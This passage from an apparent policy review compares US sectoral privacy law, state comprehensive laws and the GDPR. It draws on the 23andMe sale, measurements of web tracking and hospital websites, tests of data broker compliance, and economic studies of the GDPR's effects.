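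When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, the data of about 15 million customers was among its most valuable assets. HIPAA did not bind the company because it sold tests directly to consumers, although a hospital laboratory holding the same DNA results would have had HIPAA duties. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, a 2008 federal law, bars employers and health insurers from using genetic information against people, but it doesn't cover life and disability insurers or govern who may buy a genetic database.

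Customers got most of their protection from bankruptcy law, under which the court appointed an ombudsman to review the sale, and from 23andMe's own privacy policy, which had warned that data might be transferred in a bankruptcy. More than two dozen states objected in court, arguing that 23andMe needed each customer's consent. In June 2025 the judge approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, which agreed to keep the privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

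This may have been a good result for most customers, but it depended heavily on who happened to win the auction. The buyer's legal form also matters, because the FTC's power generally does not extend to nonprofits and many state privacy laws exempt them. The undertakings given in court therefore provide protections that a statute would provide elsewhere.

### How far the states have filled the gaps

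States have done more than Congress to cover the holders that HIPAA misses. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, counts 24 comprehensive state laws, one more than the 23 given earlier. The difference is Florida, whose law mostly applies to companies with over $1 billion in revenue that also meet another test, such as running a large app store. Francis (2025), in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, leaves Florida out for that reason. By his figures, the other laws covered about 147 million people at the end of 2025. The four states that joined in 2026 added roughly 14 million, bringing the total to a little under half the population. Some of these laws are not yet in force; the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (November 2026) gives 2027 start dates for Alabama, Louisiana and Oklahoma.

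A therapy app would need a Virginia patient's consent before using her answers about depression. California's comprehensive privacy law would generally let the app use such data until she objected, though a separate medical confidentiality statute covers mental health apps. Both states' comprehensive laws apply only to companies above a certain size. A common threshold is handling the data of 100,000 state residents, or 25,000 if the company earns a sizeable share of its revenue from selling data, so a small app with very sensitive data can fall outside these laws.

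The exemptions bring back some of the sectoral problem. A *data-level* exemption removes only the records that a federal statute already covers, while an *entity-level* exemption removes the whole organisation. Compliance Today (2026), a magazine for health compliance officers, reviewed 19 state laws as of December 2025 and found that 12 exempt entire HIPAA organisations and seven exempt only the health data. A hospital may record a visitor's number plate and phone number in its car park. Those are not patient data, so HIPAA doesn't protect them. Oregon's comprehensive law can cover them, but Texas's doesn't, because it exempts the whole hospital.

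The exemption for business associates widens the gap in coverage. Compliance Today gives the hypothetical example of a technology company with 10,000 customers, one of which is a hospital. The hospital contract makes the company a business associate, and under the plain wording of the 12 laws it is exempt for its other 9,999 customers too. A court might well refuse to read the exemption that broadly. If courts accept the plain reading, though, a company could escape a dozen state laws by signing one small hospital contract. The magazine's analysis gives no evidence that any company has done this on purpose, so for now it is a coverage gap that companies could obviously exploit.

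Some states attach duties to the data, as Ohm recommends. Washington's health data law and a similar one in Nevada do not exempt whole organisations, and Washington lets individuals sue. According to Wiley, from January 2027 Delaware's law will also apply to some companies that receive personal data from a business it covers, however small those companies are. This comes close to fixing the gap in the patient's route, where one holder's duties did not pass to the next. MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Delaware will also forbid selling sensitive data unless the sale is strictly necessary for something the consumer asked for. New Jersey's ban on such sales applies to organisations of any size, with fines of up to $50,000 per record, according to TeachPrivacy's *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026). California's governor vetoed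 a similar ban, according to Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*.

According to TeachPrivacy, California's is the only comprehensive state privacy law that gives people a right to sue, and that right covers only data breaches. Vermont's legislature passed a bill with a right to sue, but the governor vetoed it, and the state's later law has none.

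### Floors and ceilings

States could do all this partly because HIPAA sets a minimum standard and lets states go further. In 2016, HHS counted about half the states as having stricter rules for particular matters, such as HIV status, mental health or teenagers' records. As a result, a hospital group working in several states may have to handle records of the same diagnosis differently in each, a problem that a single federal standard might have solved.

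The FCRA, which governs credit reporting, sets a partial ceiling on state law. It bars states from adding their own requirements on certain listed subjects, such as the time allowed for investigating a disputed entry. On other subjects, it displaces only state laws that conflict with it. It is difficult to decide how far each listed subject extends.

Medical debt is a good example, because an unpaid bill can reveal something about a person's health. Several states have restricted the reporting of such debts on credit reports. The credit bureaus argued that federal law preempts state rules on what a report may contain. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected the broadest version of that argument in a case about Maine's law, and the CFPB took a similarly narrow view of preemption the same year. In October 2025 the CFPB reversed itself and endorsed the broad reading, although Congress had not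 changed the law. A partial ceiling can therefore leave states unsure for years whether they may fill a gap.

### Why the federal bills stalled

A comprehensive federal law would cover the discount service, the app and the broker in every state. Congress has come close to passing one at least once. Kerry (2026), who has worked on such bills since the Obama administration, describes the attempt in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. It would have displaced many state laws and, in return, limited what companies could collect and given individuals a restricted right to sue. Speaker Nancy Pelosi never brought it to a vote because California's leaders objected to losing part of their own law.

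The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 contained a similar bargain but made less progress. Its Republican sponsor removed a civil rights section to satisfy colleagues, and many of the bill's Democratic supporters then withdrew their support. Senator Ted Cruz opposed allowing private lawsuits. House Republican leaders also opposed the bill, and the committee never voted on it.

Kerry calls preemption and private lawsuits "endgame" issues, meaning that drafters have plenty of workable wording and lack only a political trade. That fits 2022 fairly well but explains 2024 less completely, since the civil rights section did at least as much damage as those two issues.

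House Republicans wrote the third attempt, the SECURE Data Act of 2026, without Democrats. It gives people rights to delete their data and opt out of its sale, and requires consent for sensitive data. It has no private right to sue, and it overrides any state law that "relates to" its provisions. In *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*, IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, expects that phrase to override state privacy laws, data broker registries and possibly some sectoral state laws. At a June hearing covered in Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, objected that Californians would lose the ability to delete their data from all brokers in one step.

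Opinions of the bill depend on what it is compared with. *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), from ITIF, a technology think tank that favours preemption, calls it a strong foundation that would end rising compliance costs. *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn't It*, from the privacy group EPIC, calls it weaker than the weakest state laws. The bill would probably help the patient in Ohio, who has no state law to lose, but it would hurt someone in Maryland, whose state bans the sale of her diagnosis.

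While Congress delayed, state laws filled part of the gap and made a federal bargain harder to reach. In 2022 the main objection came from one state, and Kerry writes that Colorado's attorney general was ready to accept a federal law at least as strong as Colorado's. More than 20 states now have protections to defend.

### The same audit in Europe

If the hospital were in Munich, the GDPR would cover all six holders. The diagnosis is health data, which nobody may use without explicit consent or one of a short list of other justifications. The broker would have to tell the patient that it had her data, usually within a month of getting it. The GDPR would also apply to an American app that offered its service to people in the EU.

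The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on the equivalent of the GoodRx question in the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case. It held that what customers enter when they order pharmacy medicines online is health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. On paper, then, the GDPR covers the diagnosis at every step, but the app and the broker may not comply.

The GDPR also has gaps, but in different places. The first is its exemption for household use, which covers a neighbour who mentions the patient's depression to a friend in a private message. The exemption is narrow. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written on a web page that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The court held that the page was not a household matter, because anyone on the internet could read it, and that the foot injury counted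 as health data.

Anonymous data are a larger exclusion. The GDPR does not apply once nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Replacing a name with a code is not normally enough, so this standard is stricter than the one that lets American hospitals sell records. But in September 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a dispute involving the EU's bank resolution authority, that coded data may be personal for the organisation that has the key and not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. Two months later the European Commission proposed adding a version of this rule to the GDPR. So even under a comprehensive law, coverage can depend on who holds the data and whether they can identify people from it. A company still does not escape the law simply by belonging to a new industry.

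National exceptions account for most of the remaining gaps. The GDPR does not cover national security, and a separate directive covers police work. Member states can restrict people's rights for purposes such as public health, add their own conditions on health and genetic data, and write their own exemptions for journalism and research. A hospital consortium that wants to study depression in several countries may therefore need a different legal basis in each, although the GDPR was intended to end such differences. American researchers who use records from several states face a similar problem, but European patients still have some legal protection in each country studied.

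## Measurements of websites and apps

The GDPR covers a diagnosis whether a hospital, an app, a data broker or an advertiser holds it. Most measurements of whether apps and brokers obey it come from computer scientists who observe companies from outside. When a browser opens a web page, it usually also fetches material from other companies. Each request typically gives the other company the visitor's IP address and the address of the page. Researchers record these requests and match them against public lists of advertising and tracking companies. They can do much the same with a phone app's traffic, or write to a company as a customer would and see whether it answers.

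### Lancieri's 26 studies

Many of the 26 studies in which Lancieri found no meaningful improvement in privacy measured websites or apps. A draft of the review from May 2021, when the count was 22, describes each study. In that draft, Lancieri gives no formal rule for choosing studies and no threshold for a "meaningful" improvement, so the verdict depends on his judgement.

Iskander Sanchez-Rola and colleagues examined 2,000 prominent websites in 2019 and found that 92% began tracking visitors before giving them any notice, and that 85% maintained or increased the tracking after visitors opted out. The Irish data protection authority checked 38 large organisations more than 18 months after the GDPR took effect and judged that 92% were breaking the rules.

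Lancieri counts four studies as more favourable to the GDPR. One followed 5,100 popular EU websites from September 2017 to April 2019 and recorded 9% fewer third-party tracking cookies on the median site, but no decline for the biggest trackers, such as Google and Facebook. Another covered 110,000 websites and estimated a 12% fall in such cookies. A reader hoping for modest progress could call these results improvements. At least one of the 22 studies hardly bears on privacy, since it looked for a change in traffic volume between internet service providers and found none.

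Lancieri acknowledges several weaknesses in cookie counts. Researchers count cookies because they are easy to see from outside, but one cookie may carry much more data than another. Google and Facebook responded to privacy laws partly by putting their tracking code inside other companies' sites and apps, where a count of third-party cookies misses it. Checking only home pages also undercounts trackers. One study found an average of 20 trackers on home pages, but 34 per page in a small sample that included pages deeper in the site. Lancieri infers that violations are probably more common than the studies suggest. That seems right, but the same weaknesses make any trend hard to interpret, because a fall in cookies may only mean that companies have switched to a less visible method.

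In *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) reviewed 125 papers on European data protection law, published between 1995 and March 2022. They object to judging success or failure without stating the criteria, and to judging the whole GDPR by studying one mechanism, such as consent. An advertising cookie set too early is weak evidence of whether an employer keeps its personnel files secure or a hospital corrects a mistaken record.

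Cookies are also an awkward test of the GDPR because two laws govern them. The ePrivacy Directive, a narrower EU law on electronic communications, creates the duty to ask before storing or reading a cookie, while the GDPR defines valid consent. Studies of tracking in Europe therefore test a comprehensive law and a more specific one together.

### The same websites from ten countries

The studies in Lancieri's review mostly examined whether European websites obeyed the law. To compare regimes, it is more useful to know whether the same websites treat people in different places differently. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) tested 525 globally popular sites through a rented server in each of ten countries, so that each visit would appear to be local. In January 2025, the researchers' software opened each site, clicked on nothing and counted connections to known trackers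 for 60 seconds. Repeated requests to one domain for the same purpose counted as a single connection. Of the 525 sites, 420 loaded properly in every country.

The average site made 4.2 tracker connections for a visitor in Germany and 5.3 for one in Spain. It made 11.2 for a visitor in Australia and 11.7 for one in California, which both have opt-out laws. The average across the two EU countries was 4.8, which is 50.5% lower than the average of 9.7 across the other eight.

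Five of those eight countries have opt-in laws: Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea. The published averages imply that these five and Canada, which is opt-out, averaged about 9.1 connections per site, much closer to California's level than to Germany's. This suggests that an opt-in default alone does not explain Germany's level. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement, which they grade as high in Germany and Spain, medium in South Korea and low in the other four opt-in countries.

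Local websites varied more. Yu and colleagues also tested 525 sites under each country's own web suffix, such as .de for Germany. German sites averaged 0.9 connections and Australian sites 14.1, and more than half of the German sites contacted no tracker. In South Korea, 75.9% of local sites contacted at least one tracker but only 1.8% showed a cookie banner, even though the country's law requires opt-in consent much as the GDPR does.

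The enforcement explanation is plausible, but this study can't establish it. Yu and colleagues assigned the grades themselves, and their main evidence for the EU's high grade is total fines across the bloc, not a figure for Germany and Spain. A low grade for India describes a law whose enforcement had not yet begun. The sample also includes only two EU countries, both graded high. Without an EU country where enforcement is weak, the data can't show whether the text of EU law or its enforcement makes the difference.

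A tracker connection is also only a stand-in for harm. The company at the other end might delete the data at once, or might add it to a profile that later costs someone an insurance policy, and the count is the same. The measure is more dependable in the other direction, because a browser that never contacts a company has sent it nothing. (Trackers can still receive data from the website's own servers, which a study of this kind does not see.)

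### Ohio, California and France

Yu and colleagues had only one American location, in a state with a comprehensive privacy law. *RegTrack* (Prasad, Vora and colleagues, 2026) had two. Its measurement system visited 743 popular websites from Ohio and California, as well as from Quebec, Mumbai, Singapore, Frankfurt, Paris and Dublin. It opened each site ten times without clicking and ten times accepting all cookies if a banner offered the choice. The results below are for Google's Chrome browser.

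The average number of tracking domains that a site contacted rose from 9.3 before consent to 33.9 after it in France, and from 48.5 to 56.2 in Ohio. Most of the trackers in Ohio had loaded before the visitor made any choice, so accepting changed little. These counts are much higher than those of Yu and colleagues, who used a different browser and different lists, so only comparisons between places within the same study are informative.

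Visitors in France meet about 80% fewer tracking domains than visitors in Ohio before accepting cookies, and about 40% fewer after. The average difference therefore depends on how many people accept. Prasad and colleagues cite a user study in which 72% did. If that share held in both places, the average visitor would meet about 27 tracking domains per site in France and 54 in Ohio. On these assumptions, an opt-in rule would roughly halve average exposure even if most people accepted. The true figure could differ, partly because fewer sites show banners in Ohio and the two sets of sites may not match.

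Ohio has no comprehensive privacy law, so a visitor there is protected only by the federal sectoral statutes and the FTC's general powers. A visitor in California has those protections and the state's comprehensive law. Comparing the two is the closest the crawls come to testing sectoral law on its own, because both visitors are in the same country and use the same websites. The text of the RegTrack paper does not give an average number of domains for California, but its tables allow other comparisons.

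| Measure | Ohio | California | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-hosted sites that showed a cookie banner | 27% | 31% | 61% |
| EU-hosted sites that showed a cookie banner | 42% | 44% | 62% |
| Share of tracking on US-hosted sites that came from sites with a banner | 10% | 17% | 81% |
| Tracking requests that stayed in the same region (the US or the European Economic Area) | 72% | 69% | 55% |
| Overlap with Ohio's heaviest-tracking tenth of sites (1 means identical) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

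Results from California are far more like those from Ohio than those from France. The difference in banners on US-hosted sites is about five sites out of 118. California's list of the heaviest trackers overlaps as much with Mumbai's and Singapore's as with Ohio's.

California's law may have effects that RegTrack did not measure. The law's default is opt-out, and RegTrack's imaginary visitor either did nothing or accepted everything, so the visitor never used the right to object. Some companies may also show Ohioans the version of a site that they built for California, which would shrink the measured difference between the two states. The comparison suggests that extending a law to nearly every industry changes little for people who take no action, if the default stays at opt-out. That fits the high count for California in the ten-country study.

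Visitors can also protect themselves, though less effectively. Compared with Chrome, Brave, a browser that blocks many trackers, cut the number of tracking domains by 31% in Ohio and by 13% in France, where there were fewer trackers to block.

The gaps between Europe and the United States are much larger than the falls of around 10% in Lancieri's more favourable studies, but the two sets of results are compatible. Several of the earlier studies compared the same websites before and after the GDPR took effect, mostly within its first year. The 2026 studies compare places at one moment, so they can't show how far apart those places were in 2017. Prasad and colleagues accept that differences in business models and regional advertising markets may explain part of the gap. For example, American visitors may be worth more to advertisers.

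Lancieri could be right that European websites widely break privacy rules, even if those rules have cut tracking substantially. The average site still contacted 9.3 tracking domains when a French visitor had not clicked on anything, and so had not consented. Some of those contacts may be lawful, since the lists that researchers use also catch harmless requests, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

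### The Brussels effect and the Brussels shield

A company that serves many countries may find it cheaper to follow the strictest law everywhere than to build a version of its product for each. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect when the strictest law is the EU's. If the effect is strong, Americans get some of the benefit of European law without Congress acting. Yu and colleagues use "Brussels shield" for the alternative, in which a site gives EU visitors the law's protections and treats everyone else as before.

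Of the 420 sites, 119 showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, which fits the Brussels effect. Another 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain, and 39 showed one only in those two countries and one other. By that count, slightly more sites exported their banners (119) than kept them mostly for Europeans (107). The remaining sites include 97 that showed no banner anywhere.

However, a banner is a weak sign of protection, because a site can show the same notice in California as in Germany while its trackers are already running in California. When Yu and colleagues tested the banners by hand on 36 sites, ignoring the banner instead of consenting reduced tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany and by 21.1% in California. Companies seem to have extended the notice to other places more readily than the limits on tracking, so the shield is the better description for tracking.

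RegTrack's results support the same conclusion. Among websites on American servers, 61% to 64% showed a banner to visitors in the three EU cities, compared with 27% to 40% for visitors elsewhere. Among websites on EU servers, the figures were 60% to 62% and 42% to 44%. The visitor's location therefore matters more than the server's. The heaviest-tracking sites were also nearly the same in France, Germany and Ireland, with an overlap of 0.90 to 0.92. Websites' behavior seems to depend on whether a visitor is in the EU, and little on which national authority is in charge.

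The lower figure for non-European visitors to EU-hosted sites is a little surprising, because the GDPR binds a company established in the EU even when its customers live elsewhere. This isn't evidence that European companies are breaking the law, since there were only 55 such sites and a company can host its site in the EU without being established there. But the figure does show how easily a website can sort its visitors by location. A company that can do this can limit the reach of a strict law without moving its head office or restructuring, by complying only for the people the law protects.

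### Hospitals

American sectoral laws do not cover most popular websites, so heavy tracking on those sites is weak evidence of how well the laws work where they apply. Hospitals are a better test because HIPAA covers them, they have a specialised regulator, and their professional norms favour confidentiality.

In *User Information Sharing and Hospital Website Privacy Policies*, McCoy, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the home pages of a random sample of 100 American hospitals between November 2023 and January 2024. They found that 96% sent visitors' information to at least one outside company's domain, and the median site sent it to nine. The researchers could find website privacy policies for only 71 of the hospitals, and 40 of those policies named at least one company that received the data. Yu and colleagues, using a different tool, found tracker connections on a similar share of globally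 popular sites visited from California, 93.3%.

Niforatos, Zheutlin and Sussman (2021), in *Prevalence of Third-Party Data Tracking by US Hospital Websites*, tested the websites of 61 of the largest and most highly ranked hospitals in June 2021 and found advertising trackers on every site. The top-ranked hospitals had the most, with a median of nine, compared with six for large nonprofit hospitals and five for large for-profit hospitals. Lack of money for compliance is therefore not an obvious explanation for the tracking. Two thirds of the sites sent information to Facebook.

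It is less clear whether this tracking breaks HIPAA, because the statute protects patients' information and a person who looks up a hospital's visiting hours may not be a patient. *Beyond the click* (Atasoy, McDonough and Zhang, 2025) describes the dispute. In December 2022 HHS advised that an IP address linked to a visit to a hospital's web page could count as protected health information. In 2023 HHS and the FTC sent warning letters to 130 healthcare providers. The American Hospital Association challenged the guidance in court, which left the law's reach uncertain. Some of the tracking may therefore fall outside HIPAA even when the law covers the organisation.

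In other cases hospitals accepted that HIPAA applied. Advocate Aurora Health reported in 2022 that trackers on its website had disclosed the information of 3 million patients to companies such as Meta. Community Health Network reported a similar disclosure affecting about 1.5 million patients in 2023. Both filed their reports under HIPAA, which covered these patients but did not prevent the disclosures.

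Atasoy and colleagues also examined archived copies of hospital websites from 2012 to 2023 for tracking pixels, small pieces of code that send a visitor's activity to another company. They found third-party pixels in 66% of their observations, each covering one hospital in one year. Use of these pixels was associated with a 1.4 percentage point increase in the chance of a data breach the following year; the average chance was 3%. They found no such link for pixels that hospitals ran themselves, or for breaches caused by lost documents and devices. Some hospitals reported the pixels' own disclosures as breaches, which may explain part of the link.

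HHS issued its guidance ten years after the start of the period in which Atasoy and colleagues found pixels in common use. This delay counts against the argument that a specialised regulator will notice problems early. The agency may know a great deal about how hospitals handle medical records but much less about their marketing departments.

A comprehensive law does not remove trackers from health websites either. *Analysis of web tracking and geolocation of German-language health websites* reports fewer trackers than earlier studies found on health sites in other countries, and attributes part of the difference to European and Swiss privacy law. Almost half of the sites still used cookies for tracking. The study covered health information sites in general, not only hospital sites, so its results are only loosely comparable with the American figures.

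### Children's apps and consent on phones

COPPA, which has a parental consent rule, is another sectoral law with a clear target. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025), a study of parental control apps, summarises an earlier analysis of more than 68,000 apps in Google Play's Designed for Families programme. That analysis found that one in ten shared data, including personal identifiers, with outside companies without disclosing this in its privacy policy.

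That tests whether the policies were accurate. The share of apps that broke COPPA could be higher or lower, because an app can disclose its sharing and still lack a parent's consent, while COPPA may allow some undisclosed sharing. Parental control apps did worse in a separate, smaller study in the same paper. Of those apps, 34% sent personal information without proper consent, and 72% passed data to outside companies that their privacy policies did not mention.

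Developers build apps from ready-made components supplied by advertising and analytics companies, and interviews suggest that many don't understand what data those components collect and send. If so, many violations are unintentional. A rule for the companies that supply the components may prevent more of these violations than heavier fines on developers would, because one faulty component can put thousands of apps in breach.

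European law has had similar problems with phone apps. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) examined Android apps that use the Transparency and Consent Framework, the advertising industry's standard system for recording a user's choices. In traffic from the spring of 2025, up to 66% of these apps shared the phone's advertising ID without consent, and games did so most often. The ID lets companies recognise the same device in different apps.

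The 66% and one-in-ten figures measure different violations, so comparing them does not show that COPPA works better than the GDPR. But they are a reason not to assume that the European advantage on websites extends to apps. Lancieri noted in 2021 that few studies had looked at phones, where tracking is often more invasive than in a browser.

### Writing to the data brokers

California's comprehensive privacy law covers much of the data brokers' trade, while no sectoral statute does. It gives residents the right to have their data deleted and to stop its sale. A separate state law requires brokers to register each year, so researchers can test every company on the official list.

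van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues (2026), in *Let My Data Go*, did this in late 2025, when the register held 535 brokers. They invented two Californians and sent deletion requests in one name and opt-out requests in the other. Many brokers were out of reach from the start. Some had broken forms or gave no contact details, and more than 80 asked for information that the researchers could not or would not invent, such as a Social Security number. In the end 322 brokers received a deletion request and 358 an opt-out request.

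Brokers must tell the consumer what they have done about a deletion request within 45 days, unless they ask for an extension. In this test, 70% of brokers never told the consumer. For opt-outs, 22% demanded proof of identity, which the state's rules forbid. Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented people, and one enclosed a sample of its records that contained information about real people. The work took two computer science students about 45 hours.

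Because the two people did not exist, the brokers had nothing to delete, and the study cannot show whether they would have deleted a real person's data. Some brokers may also have treated their website's confirmation page as an answer. An earlier test, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), avoided the first problem by using a real person's details to ask brokers what data they held. More than 40% of the brokers did not reply.

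In comparable European tests, response rates depended heavily on the type of company. In the studies that van Kempen and colleagues list, 55% to 93% of popular websites and phone apps answered access requests under the GDPR. Among tracking services, which like brokers have little contact with the public, 58% answered requests in 2018, compared with 57% of California's brokers in 2024–25. The years and methods differ, but two comprehensive laws with very different penalties got almost the same response rate from companies that do not depend on the goodwill of the people whose data they hold, as one would expect from Lancieri's account of exit and voice.

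*Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) examined duties that can be checked without posing as a customer. California requires each data broker to publish how many requests it received in the previous year and how it handled them. After the July 2025 deadline, only 9% of 522 brokers had fully met the requirement, and 45% had published no figures. One missing category was enough to fall short of full compliance, but fewer than 55% reported even the most common types of request.

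The researchers then examined how a sample of 250 brokers handled requests. They estimate that 43% of all registered brokers did not give people a way to use every right the law provides, and that 37% demanded identity checks where the rules forbid them. One broker made the researchers solve eight puzzles in a row to prove they were human. Gueorguieva and colleagues blame weak enforcement, unclear rules, and the decision to let each broker design its own process.

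Both studies probably make the industry look better than it is, because they cover only companies that registered. Earlier research found hundreds of brokers that had registered in one American state but not in others. Still, California is unusual in having a list of brokers to check. The GDPR applies to brokers but does not single them out, and European authorities have mostly investigated them one at a time. California's narrow registration law has made it easier to test compliance with the state's broad privacy law, and should make that law easier to enforce.

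Under the Delete Act of 2023, the state has since built a website where a resident can send a single deletion request to all registered brokers at once. Brokers had to begin acting on these requests in August 2026, after both studies had collected their data, and must collect new ones at least every 45 days. From 2028 each broker must also pay for an independent audit every three years. Until then, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a broker that reports a deletion has carried it out.

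## Natural experiments: effects on firms, markets and people

Counting trackers in Ohio and France on the same day shows a gap between the two places, but not its cause. Economists try to identify the cause by comparing firms before and after a change in the law. Other things change over the same period, so they also follow a control group the law does not cover and measure how much more the covered firms changed. They call this method difference-in-differences.

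In an invented example, European and American firms each store 100 units of data before a European privacy law takes effect. Two years later, the European firms store 150 units and the American firms 200. If European storage would have doubled without the law, as American storage did, the law left it 25% lower than it would have been. Economists test this assumption by checking whether storage in the two groups followed similar trends before the law. Similar trends make the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

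The GDPR is hard to study with natural experiments. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) explains that the law often affects the control group too, because an American shop that ships to Europe must comply and some companies applied their European policies worldwide. Compliance also varied. Most firms in one survey admitted they were not ready when the law took effect in May 2018, so a small measured effect may only mean firms ignored it.

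The GDPR also affects the data researchers use to study it. After the law took effect, websites using Adobe's analytics software recorded about 12% fewer page views and sales from EU users, but visitors who refuse tracking disappear from these records even if they visit as often as before. Samuel Goldberg and colleagues, who analysed the records, could attribute a fall of only about 0.5% to a real loss of business. The rest of the recorded fall might have come from people withholding consent.

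Nearly all of the GDPR literature measures the effects of stricter rules, meaning larger fines and more demanding duties, and provides little evidence on whether a law should be sectoral or comprehensive. The law that the GDPR replaced was already comprehensive, so studies of the 2018 change compare a strict comprehensive law with a milder one. The American firms in the control group were under sectoral law both before and after 2018, and the method subtracts any difference that existed before the change.

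### Data storage and profits

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from one of the largest cloud-computing providers to compare about 16,300 European firms with 16,400 American firms in the same industries and with similar earlier usage. It excludes firms that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic. Storage in the two groups moved together until the GDPR. European firms then stored 13% less than the American firms in the first year and 26% less in the second, when they also did 15% less computing. These declines are relative to the American firms, so European firms may not have deleted any data.

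Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, reject the gap in data storage as evidence of the law's effect. The gap was largest among manufacturers, at 40%, compared with 18% for service firms, although manufacturers probably hold less personal data. They suspect that the AI boom caused it, because AI investment more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 while it stagnated in Europe. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers had less sophisticated systems and may have complied by keeping less data. The timing fits the GDPR well, but it also fits the AI boom, and the provider's records cannot settle the matter because they show how many gigabytes a firm stores, not whether the data describe people.

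Economists disagree about whether the decline would be harmful, even if the GDPR caused it. Johnson lists it among the few measured improvements in consumer privacy. Martin and von Grafenstein think it would be very concerning, because it would mean the law was keeping European companies from making more use of data.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22%. Data make up a small part of most firms' spending, so total variable production costs rose by only about 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software. This increase comes to €18.1 billion a year across the European firms in the industries they studied, excluding fixed costs such as a data protection officer's salary.

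*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) used the accounts of firms in 61 countries and compared industries by the share of output each sold to the EU before the law. Exposed firms lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales on average. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

An 8% loss of profit could be compatible with a 0.6% rise in costs. A firm with revenue of 100 and costs of 90 earns 10. If its costs rise by 0.6%, its profit falls to 9.46, a loss of 5.4%, before any fixed costs. For a manufacturer, whose costs rose by 0.1%, the same calculation gives a loss of only 0.9%, so the 8% average still seems high. The measure of exposure to the EU may also reflect other European troubles after 2018, though Chen and colleagues ran several checks for this. Heli Koski and Nelli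 Valmari compared nearly 267,000 European and American firms and, according to Johnson's summary, found no clear effect on profit margins overall but a fall of 1.9% in data-intensive industries.

### The missing apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. When the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and launches of new apps fell by 47%. Many of the apps that were never launched would probably have found users, since the number of new apps that became popular fell by almost the same proportion as the total. From this, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third.

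They had no control group, because the GDPR applies to any app with European users. Kollnig and Binns (2022) offered another explanation within weeks, in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*. Google had begun to remove outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale for the first time in its store's ten-year history. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before the GDPR.

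Kollnig and Binns call Apple's store a natural control group. It isn't quite one, since the GDPR covered Apple's apps too, but the comparison still damages the claim that the law drove out a third of all apps. If it had, Apple's store should have shown a similar loss.

The GDPR probably pushed some developers out of the market. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Johnson also reports a British study in which sectors under closer scrutiny from the privacy regulator had 12% less market entry and 13% more exit. These figures make a modest effect on apps credible, but they don't support the estimate of a third, which researchers could correct only with Google's records of what it removed.

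Privacy may not have improved much in the remaining apps either. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found limited change in tracking.

### Investors and tracking vendors

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, could react to the GDPR faster than most firms. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* describes a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman that compared monthly deals in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere. Deals in EU technology ventures fell by 26% relative to American ones, according to Johnson. The falls were largest for early-stage companies and for those that dealt in data, sold to consumers or worked in health or finance, as one would expect if the GDPR was responsible.

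The comparison exaggerates the European loss if investors moved their money from Europe to America, because that would have raised the American figures. European venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP and American investment 0.7%, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. Even if every lost European deal went to America, the true European fall would be large, at about 21%, assuming that the two economies are about the same size and that deal numbers follow the money.

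American investors account for much of the decline. Using deals from 2014 to 2019, Jia, Jin and colleagues found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors did fewer deals in the EU and more often joined groups led by a European investor. A later version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also found fewer Americans leading groups or investing alone. European start-ups may therefore have lost advice and contacts as well as money. But total European venture investment kept growing until 2021, and studies whose data end in 2019 can't show whether the gap lasted.

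The effect on tracking vendors is better documented, including how quickly it faded. These vendors supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and social media buttons. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, visited more than 27,000 websites throughout 2018 through a connection that made the researchers appear to be in France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors. They tended to keep the largest ones, especially Google's and Facebook's, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

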